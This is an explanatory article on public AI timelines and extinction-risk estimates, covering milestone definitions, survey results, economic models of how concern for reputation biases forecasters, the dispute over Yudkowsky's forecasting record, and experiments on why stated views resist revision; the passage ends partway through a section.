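# How public AI timelines and risk estimates affect reputation, group identity and the revision of views

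## What AI timelines and risk estimates are, and who states them

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers, forecasters, company heads and their critics now routinely state both estimates in public. Other people quote these estimates, plan around them and judge whoever gave them.

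A full timeline is a probability distribution that gives the chance, for every future date, that the milestone will have arrived by then. Someone who says "AGI in 2034" has usually reduced this distribution to one date. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though forecasters define it differently. A p(doom) is a single probability that means little unless the speaker specifies which outcome counts as doom, by when, and on what assumptions.

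### The choice of milestone

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a series of AI milestones. An early one is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines two more advanced milestones. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between those humans and the median professional.

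All of these concern what AI can do. People also forecast what happens to the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several events of this kind: the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death.

One person can hold a different date for each milestone. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, gave several in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He gave AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median wait after that was four years for AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years for the point at which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Medians do not add up exactly, but readers could fairly report Alexander's date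 as either 2034 or the mid-2040s, depending on the milestone.

Small changes of wording can move a date by decades. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The form of the question also mattered. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

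### One belief, three dates

Most people's timelines are right-skewed. AI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could take a very long time, so the curve has a short left side and a long right tail. The mean, median and mode therefore differ.

Take an invented forecaster on 1 January 2027 who thinks AGI is probably some years off but might take many decades if current methods stall. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has roughly this shape. Let the median wait be m = 10 years and the spread be σ = 1. Then:

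| Summary | Calculation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Modal year (the single most likely year) | the curve peaks at m × e^(−σ²) ≈ 3.7 years | 2030 |
| Median (50% chance by then) | m = 10 years | start of 2037 |
| 90th percentile (90% chance by then) | m × e^(1.28σ) ≈ 36 years | 2063 |

The forecaster can truthfully tell one interviewer that 2030 is the likeliest year for AGI to arrive, another that there is a 50% chance it arrives by 2037, and a third that there is a 10% chance it will still not have arrived in 2063. These statements sound like those of an enthusiast, a moderate and a sceptic. The first is the weakest prediction, because the forecaster gives AGI only about a 6.5% chance of arriving in 2030 and about an 18% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If 2030 ends without AGI, that will be an outcome the forecaster considered 82% likely.

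Real forecasts can be more spread out than this. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was also a mode. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note that their medians had been somewhat longer.

### What a p(doom) leaves out

Three estimates of extinction risk reported in autumn 2026 differ in their time frames and conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In the essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important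 Questions*, Irving (2026), a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" from the development of smarter-than-human AI.

These numbers are answers to different questions. Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, while Williams's has a three-year limit and a condition. The condition alone can account for a large difference. For example, someone might put the risk at 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and think a slowdown is as likely as not. Their overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, and they could honestly give a journalist either 70% or 40%.

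How the outcome is defined matters as much. AI Impacts asks about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where everyone survives. Estimates are much higher when the outcome is less severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. It defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so a headline that put this result beside Hubinger's figure would mislead readers.

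Even people in the field use the vaguer phrases to mean different things. When Lifland wrote in November 2026 that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such words as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

### Own judgement and borrowed judgement

A bare number also doesn't show how much it depends on other people's opinions. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from their own assessment of the arguments, before giving weight to anyone else's opinion. It can draw on arguments learned from others, but not on the mere fact that well-informed people hold a view. An *all-things-considered estimate* is what the person believes after also weighing those people's views and the limits of their own model.

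Suppose a researcher's own reading of the evidence gives an AI timeline of 2032, while colleagues whose judgement she trusts as much as her own cluster around 2044. She might report 2032, or average the two and report 2038, and listeners can't tell which she has done unless she says so. The average is usually the better guide for her own career decisions, but 2032 is more useful to a group pooling what its members know, because 2038 already includes her colleagues' opinions and the group would count them twice.

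Some forecasters show how they adjusted their estimates. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Alexander wrote that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. He sided with Lifland's later dates over those of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, partly because Lifland's arguments persuaded him and partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons".

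### How stating dates became routine

Researchers have made confident predictions about AI since the field's early years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That same year, the statistician I. J. Good expressed a similar expectation as a probability, judging it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the century ended.

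The predicted dates passed, funding rose and fell, and many AI researchers stopped offering new dates. The evidence that they stopped is mostly recollection, such as the running joke, retold in ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), that AGI was always twenty years away. Those who kept predicting dates often based them on computer hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy instead estimated the computation needed to *train* a brain-like system, and its median date was 2050.

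Surveys let researchers give dates without putting their names to them. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2061. Six years later the date was 2060. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the next autumn the date had moved up to 2047. Grace and colleagues note that in the same period several companies released new models, two open letters on AI safety drew wide publicity, and governments made their first moves to regulate AI. From then on, company heads and researchers were asked for their estimates in ordinary interviews. The term p(doom) spread from online forums into the press, and in some circles a person's p(doom) also became a sign of which group they belonged to.

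AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth and latest round in this series in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the 50% date moved earlier to 2042 for all tasks and was 2098 for all occupations. The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% in a year. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

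### Who states them, and what for

Some people make forecasts professionally. The AI Futures Project publishes a model whose settings anyone can change, and it revises its dates several times a year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues said their goal for *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. They also hoped to start a wide conversation about steering towards good futures, a different aim that can encourage a more vivid story. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). On prediction sites such as Metaculus, any registered user can enter a probability and see the crowd's.

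Safety researchers need timelines to plan, since someone who expects AGI in three years has little reason to start a ten-year research programme. They also state numbers to persuade, and Irving's essay in *TIME* had a far larger audience than any technical paper. Academics are often more doubtful. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. With only 25 people interviewed, this is weak evidence about the two groups.

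Company leaders have the clearest financial interest in predicting AGI soon. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within about five years. A near date can attract investors, as well as staff who want to be there when AGI arrives. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called scenarios of this kind from outside the companies "practically marketing materials" for companies that want to raise huge sums. The incentive does not settle whether the dates are wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. Todd had a stake in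 the answer because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

Sceptics publish in the same places and have stakes too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argued that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling far shorter tasks than the best-known forecasts imply. He wants forecasters to give such data priority over benchmarks. Like many writers on every side of the question, he also asks readers to pay for his newsletter.

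### The spread in 2026

Estimates made in 2026 range from "already here" to "never". Some respondents in a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers gave estimates at the early end, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported in Romanian. The best-documented later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

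| Who, and when in 2026 | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll, October (Playtech) | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists already; 24.3% say within two years; 3.9% say never |
| AI Futures Project, November (Zvi) | SAR; TED-AI | SAR likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028; both assume no substantial deliberate slowdown |
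| Scott Alexander, June (Astral Codex Ten) | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Superforecasters, April–May (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI experts, April–May (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from the definitions in the middle column. The institute defines AGI strictly. A commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. More than half the panel must then agree that such a system exists.

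The last two rows are conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For someone who holds both of the experts' median views, the unconditional 50% date is where the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts' conditional curve passes 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the date most readers would take "median" to mean lies between those years. The panel also answered about six months before the AI Futures Project made its November estimates, which drew on new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Some of the gap between the two may therefore be due to timing, and measuring how much would require asking the panel again.

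## How forecasters gain and lose reputation

A published forecast changes what people think of the forecaster, and the figure that most helps their reputation can differ from their honest estimate. This makes the spread of dates in 2026 harder to interpret. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly among professional forecasters of growth and interest rates. In their models, concern for reputation can tempt forecasters either to stay close to the crowd or to stand apart from it. The evidence about AI forecasters is much thinner and consists mostly of public arguments.

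### Staying close to the crowd

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their standing in the job market can rationally copy one another and ignore what they know. Their model of investment also applies easily to forecasts. Two forecasters speak in turn, and each has some private evidence. Each is either skilled or guessing, and nobody, including the forecaster, knows which. The audience hears both forecasts, later learns what happened, and judges how likely each forecaster is to be skilled.

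In the model, skilled forecasters also tend to see the same evidence, so they are usually right together and sometimes wrong together, while guessers err at random. A disagreement between two forecasters therefore suggests that at least one of them is guessing. The assumption of shared evidence fits AI forecasters fairly well, since they read many of the same benchmark results.

Here is an invented example. An AI milestone is equally likely to come "soon" or "late", and half of all forecasters are skilled. The skilled ones all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. A guesser's evidence is a coin flip. Ann has honestly said "soon", and Bob's evidence points to "late". If the audience takes Bob at his word, Bayes' rule gives these chances that he is skilled:

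| | The milestone comes soon | The milestone comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Bob agrees with Ann ("soon") | 65% | 46% |
| Bob dissents ("late") | 13% | 53% |

If Bob is wrong, his reputation ends up at 13% if he dissented from Ann and 46% if he agreed with her. Being right also helps him more if Ann is right too. His evidence and Ann's cancel out, so he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. His expected reputation is about 56% if he agrees and 33% if he dissents, so he says "soon", as Ann did.

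An audience that understands this will learn nothing from Bob's agreement and will still give him a 50% chance of being skilled. That is better for him than 33%, so he still agrees, and the audience gets only one person's evidence from two forecasts.

In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding doesn't require shared evidence. Scharfstein and Stein had needed it only because they also assumed that a forecaster's evidence, taken alone, reveals nothing about his skill. In the example, that assumption holds only if the odds start even. If they start at 60–40 in favour of "soon", and skilled forecasters' errors are independent, Bob can expect others to put the chance that he is skilled at 48% if he agrees with Ann and 42% if he dissents. His evidence and Ann's cancel out, so he still thinks "soon" is likelier, and he wants to look like someone whose evidence pointed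 that way.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that even a lone forecaster can be pulled towards the common view. Suppose most people expect AGI around 2040, one forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest estimate is 2035. If she reports it, an audience that assumes she is honest can infer that her evidence pointed to 2030. When AGI arrives, that audience will judge her skill by how close her evidence came to the actual date. Because her own best guess is 2035, she would rather they think her evidence pointed to 2035. She therefore states the date that an honest forecaster with such evidence would give, which is halfway between 2035 and 2040.

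An honest forecaster gives her private evidence the weight w = τ/(τ + ν), where τ is the precision of that evidence and ν is the precision of the common view. A forecaster who shades her answer toward the common view gives her evidence the weight w² instead. In the example, the weight falls from a half to a quarter.

Biasing a forecast towards the common view stops helping a forecaster's reputation once the audience expects it. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in equilibrium, where the audience correctly anticipates what forecasters do, forecasts can't reveal everything the forecaster knows. In the simplest informative equilibrium, the forecaster says only "high" or "low", which is vague but no longer biased towards the common view. On this account, a researcher who will say only that AGI is "closer than people think" may be protecting their reputation as well as admitting uncertainty.

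### Standing apart from it

Rewarding forecasters for being right when others are wrong encourages them to depart from the consensus. *Business Week* used to offer such a reward by printing a profile, with a photograph, of the economist whose forecast for the previous year had come closest. Ottaviani and Sørensen model a forecaster's expected credit in this kind of contest as the chance of being right divided by the number of people who would share the prize.

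Suppose forecasters who name the right date share a prize equally. If 100 forecasters name a consensus date that has a 50% chance of being right, each can expect 0.5/100 = 0.005 of the prize. A forecaster who alone names an outlying date with a 5% chance can expect 0.05 of the prize, ten times as much, despite being a tenth as likely to be right.

Others will notice this and move too. If everyone cares only about the prize, they keep moving until every date offers the same expected winnings. With 100 forecasters, about 50 end up on the consensus date and about five on the outlying one, and each expects 0.01 of the prize. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) derived this result for forecasters with identical beliefs. Their stated forecasts spread out to match the probabilities they privately agree on, so an outsider would think they deeply disagreed.

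Ottaviani and Sørensen add private evidence to the contest. Forecasters then put too much weight on their own evidence, because the crowd clusters around the common view and there is less competition further out. The equilibrium weight is (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν. When the private evidence and the common view are equally precise, this comes to about 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5. The same forecaster, with evidence for 2030 and a common view of 2040, could therefore give any of three dates:

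| What she wants | Weight on her own evidence | Date she states |
|---|---|---|
| To give an honest estimate | 0.50 | 2035 |
| To look well informed to an audience that takes her at her word | 0.25 | mid-2037 |
| To win a contest in which everyone is trying to stand out | 0.62 | late 2033 |

In this model, forecasters exaggerate in whichever direction their evidence points. Someone with evidence for 2060 would state a date later than the one they believe, so the model applies as much to AI sceptics as to people who expect AGI soon. Exaggeration also does less damage than herding, because a listener who knows that forecasters are competing for attention can, in principle, correct for it and work out what they know. The listener can't recover evidence that a herding forecaster left out of their answer.

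Whether forecasters are more tempted to be cautious or to exaggerate depends partly on how well they know their own ability. Those who don't know it gain by being cautious, while those who do have a reason to exaggerate. Skilled people's honest estimates stray further from the common view, so a bold forecast looks like a sign of skill. The two models also imply different patterns in the data. If contests drive behaviour, forecasts above the common view should be too high on average, and those below it too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two empirical studies that found strong evidence of this pattern.

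### What economists and political experts do

Laster and colleagues tested whether forecasters who benefit more from publicity make more unusual forecasts. They used 1,197 predictions of the next year's growth in the US economy, which 129 firms and other organisations had sent to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Industrial corporations mostly use forecasts for their own planning, so they should care about accuracy, while independent consultants need to attract clients. The corporations' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and the independent consultants' by 0.82. Banks, securities firms and econometric modellers fell in between.

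The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in these distances. Independents may have used different methods, and Laster and colleagues mention overconfidence among forecasters as a rival explanation. But the independents weren't consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Their forecasts were just further out and had the largest errors.

Standing out reduced accuracy. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it between 1977 and 1986 and ten between 1987 and 1995, but no firm did so in both. A single good run was therefore a poor guide to who would do well next, even though forecasts could be checked against results every year.

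Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) found that forecasters become more radical and less accurate as they grow older and more established. The details come from *The Numbers Game* (1996), an early account of the research in The University of Chicago Magazine. Lamont used *Business Week*'s year-end surveys from 1971 to 1992, which covered 118 economists and 15 computer models. For every ten years of experience, an economist's growth forecast moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, when growth was often only 2 or 3%. The change was concentrated among 11 people who founded consulting firms in their own names, while economists who stayed with one employer changed little.

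Eleven people is a small group, and Stark's (1997) *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* used a different survey and contradicted Lamont's results. That survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast, which would remove much of the motive to stand out. The contrasting results fit Lamont's explanation, but the surveys also differed in method, and Stark argued that a more general theory could account for both sets of results.

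Forecasters can risk being bold partly because people remember correct forecasts better than wrong ones. Laster and colleagues note that newspapers want economists to keep taking part in their surveys, so they celebrate the winner and rarely name the worst performer. They also describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which a forecaster can make a name without being right, because a journalist who wants a pessimist for balance will call one already on file. Forecasters who make their names this way should always err in the same direction, whereas someone trying to win a contest might forecast too high one year and too low the next.

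For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 probability estimates over about two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or little change, and the expert gave each a probability. Better-known experts were less accurate on average. Experts who explained most things through one big idea made more confident but less accurate predictions, and appealed more to the media.

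Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so the famous ones had little reason to exaggerate, and their errors probably reflect what they believed. This suggests that the press also selects confident people, in addition to any incentive they have to exaggerate. The most quoted AI forecasts may therefore be further from the average than a typical forecast, even if everyone quoted is sincere.

### Credit before the outcome

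An economist who forecasts next year's growth can be checked in about 12 months, when a government agency publishes the figure. It may take decades to check a forecast of AGI, and people may then disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In the meantime, audiences decide whom to invite, hire and believe.

Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss an earlier model in which the audience never learns the outcome. Forecasters who know something about their own ability then exaggerate, because the audience can judge their skill only by their boldness. They are more cautious if the audience can compare each forecast with what others are saying at the time. An AI researcher may therefore feel pressure to be cautious in front of a hiring committee that knows what respected colleagues expect, and to exaggerate for a podcast host who would like a striking number.

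The risk of being visibly wrong also depends on the forecast. Someone who says AGI will arrive by 2028 will look wrong in 2029 if it hasn't. Someone who says 2060 will look wrong sooner if AGI arrives early, but can't look right until 2060. A prediction that AGI will never arrive can be refuted but not confirmed. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to give the forecaster credit, and survival is only weak evidence against a p(doom) of 20%. The basic models also assume that a forecast can't change the outcome, but many people publish AI forecasts because they hope to change it.

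### The track-record dispute

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single AI system that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Forecasters on Metaculus began predicting earlier dates for a weak form of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, mocked them on Twitter for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", toward views he had reached years before.

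In the LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) compared Yudkowsky to a pundit who always warns of a coming recession, says nobody can know when, and takes credit after every fall in the market. Jotto999 argued that forecasters earn credit only if they record their forecasts in advance, word them so that people will agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky could have entered his own distribution on Metaculus but hadn't.

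Yudkowsky had explained why he avoided giving timelines. He thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking, feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and worried about the effect on other people's mental health. But he conceded that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who constantly tells others they are doomed is hardly sparing their feelings.

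Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, objected that the quotations didn't show Yudkowsky claiming a great track record. Jotto999 accepted this and changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but said that he too had little track record and that outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus over either him or Yudkowsky. He agreed with Yudkowsky about Gato, since it only combined components that researchers had already published.

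A Metaculus forecaster, David Johnston, then gave a reason for the update that had little to do with how capable AI was. The question required one system to handle both language tasks and game playing, and Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build one. Gato showed that someone would, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. When a crowd moves towards a pundit's date because of a question's detailed criteria, the pundit will still look prescient.

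Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote the fullest defence. He argued that Yudkowsky had said Metaculus was wrong about one very hard question, which is ordinary for a specialist and doesn't require being a better forecaster in general. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky shouldn't get much public credit without having said how far off the crowd was. He first wrote that Yudkowsky hadn't clearly stated his view in advance, then corrected himself because the remark about a median before 2050 came earlier. He also argued that most of what anyone knows comes from checking ideas against facts they already have. He thought written predictions deserve extra weight because they protect against hindsight and dishonesty, but that people shouldn't have to treat everything else as worthless.

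Bensinger also argued that Yudkowsky expects AI progress to come in jumps, so his view implies few confident predictions about the next few years. That description may be correct, but it means near-term evidence can seldom count against the view. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued with Yudkowsky at length, replied that Yudkowsky kept making comparisons anyway by saying that other people's methods left them unprepared for each new advance. Anyone who criticizes a forecasting method should name a better one so that people can compare the two.

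Christiano and Yudkowsky had managed to agree on one test, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano calculated that a gold medal would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view relative to his own, and that a failure would reduce them by less than a tenth. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The result favoured Yudkowsky, and the forecast met most of Jotto999's conditions, but it is only one forecast. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal less likely than not, unless his "at least 16%" meant a probability above 50%.

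Yudkowsky had also said that events had supported his views more than those of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he debated in 2008 whether a small project could suddenly build AI powerful enough to take over the world. Christiano partly agreed. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how soon AI would matter. Hanson had relied on researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come towards human ability, and one of them put progress on reasoning by analogy at 5% in 20 years. When Christiano tried ten analogy puzzles on an OpenAI model in 2022, it got nine right. But he counted the size of AI projects against Yudkowsky, who had imagined a handful of people, whereas projects now cost billions.

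Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed that last point. He recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3, and he expected teams of about ten to keep advancing the field. Ten months later Zack M. Davis, another commenter, counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against him. Davis also noted that Hanson had clearly been wrong to expect AI to use a hand-built database of common-sense facts well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. But Davis thought this way of scoring an old debate was too subjective to count as a track record, because deciding afterwards which worldview's holders should have been less surprised is nearly as easy as rationalising the worldview itself.

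The same problem affects Yudkowsky's critics. In June 2022, Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collected examples of what he considered poor predictions by Yudkowsky. Garfinkel later explained that he had already formed a low opinion of Yudkowsky's record while reading old papers and mailing lists, and acknowledged that how he found the examples mattered for judging how representative they were. Bensinger complained that Jotto999 had promoted the essay while holding Yudkowsky to strict standards. Jotto999 agreed that the essay wasn't a forecasting record either, but said that people must be able to question pundits whom nobody can formally score.

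Later evidence supports the direction of Yudkowsky's complaint more than his claim to credit. Superforecasters lagged so far in Todd's comparison that the crowd Yudkowsky mocked may well have been too slow. But without his own distribution from 2022, nobody can say how much better he would have done. A later reviewer of Jotto999's post said they kept returning to its main point, but thought it had singled out Yudkowsky unfairly, since few people in the community had a significant forecasting record.

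## Why a publicly stated estimate is hard to revise

Forecasters who publish a date or a p(doom), as Jotto999 wanted Yudkowsky to do, give others something to score. If new evidence changes their estimate, they may have to choose between stating the new number and standing by the one they are known for. Most of the research on this choice comes from experiments on students, economic models and a long study of political experts. The direct evidence about AI comes mainly from two Forecasting Research Institute projects in which people who disagreed about AI risk debated it for weeks or months.

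### Writing an answer down

In the classic experiment on commitment, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 New York University students which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but each student also saw or heard three other people's answers, and on 24 of the 36 trials those three agreed on a plainly wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the three were actors. In the anonymous version, each student sat behind a partition, and the others' "answers" were lights that an accomplice switched on.

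Some students wrote down their own answer before learning what the others thought. Deutsch and Gerard then counted how often, out of 24 chances, students gave the majority's wrong answer:

| What the student did first | Errors, anonymous | Errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it after each trial | 3.9 | not tested |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet, to throw away later | 1.4 | 1.7 |
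| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Students who signed their sheets were no better protected than those who didn't. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students with unsigned sheets still felt that others could see what they had written. The pad, which came closest to a purely private commitment, protected students less than the sheets did.

Commitment was useful in this experiment because it helped people keep correct answers when the group was wrong. Forecasters may get the same benefit from writing down their own estimate before looking at anyone else's. Commitment can presumably also make people keep wrong answers, but this experiment couldn't test that, since nearly everyone's first answer was right and nobody offered better evidence. People also have much less at stake in a judgement about a line than in a forecast they have defended for years.

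### Having to justify it

People who expect to explain their views sometimes think harder and sometimes just defend themselves. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found that the response depended on whether people had already stated a position. They asked 325 students about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. In half the conditions, students wrote out their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and in the other half they marked their position first. Some students believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify them in a recorded conversation with another student, whose politics they might or might not know.

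Coders then graded the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A student who saw only one side of capital punishment scored 1, and one who worried about both terrible crimes and executing the innocent scored 3. Among students who hadn't yet taken a position, expecting to justify their views to someone whose own views they didn't know raised the average from 1.56 to 2.05. Among those who had taken a position, the same expectation lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39, making their thoughts more one-sided. Taking a position made no significant difference when the answers were confidential.

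A researcher who publishes an AGI date and then discusses it on podcasts is in that situation. But the experiment measured how people reasoned, not whether they changed their position when the evidence changed. Even the most thoughtful group averaged near the bottom of the scale.

Students who knew their partner's politics and had time to write out their thoughts tended to move towards the partner's views. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock compared some shifts of this kind to an elastic band, because people return to their earlier views once the audience has gone. A forecaster who sounds more worried at a safety conference, or less worried at an investors' meeting, may therefore still hold the same view as before.

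### Looking skilled by staying put

People have a reason to stay consistent even when nobody demands an explanation. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) starts from the idea that people who know a subject tend to give the same answer repeatedly, because each answer reflects the same truth.

Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question twice, using fresh evidence each time. An expert is right 90% of the time and a guesser 50%. The expert will give the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the guesser 50% of the time. If half of all speakers are experts, an audience that never learns the right answer should put the chance that a speaker is an expert at 62% if the speaker gave the same answer twice, and at 26% if the speaker switched.

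Falk and Zimmermann tested this idea in a simple experiment in which participants could form a view of one another's skill. Consistency was correlated with skill, other people valued it, and participants acted more consistently as a result. An earlier version of the work, *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), included an experiment suggesting that early commitment is crucial. AGI forecasters have particular reason to care about looking consistent, because their audience can compare their statements long before it learns the outcome. But once people start repeating themselves to look skilled, repetition becomes a less reliable sign of skill.

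In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) showed how the pressure can change over a career. They modelled a manager who keeps adjusting an investment while learning about the project. Employers can't see the manager's information, so they judge its quality from the adjustments.

The same reasoning applies to an AI timeline. Imagine two forecasters who both start from a common view of 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years. Every year each receives a new clue to the date. The skilled forecaster's clues have a typical error of five years and the other's ten, and both weigh their clues correctly. Their stated dates will typically move by these amounts:

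| | Skilled forecaster | Less skilled forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, compared with the common view | 8.9 years | 7.1 years |
| First revision | 3.0 years | 4.1 years |
| Second revision | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

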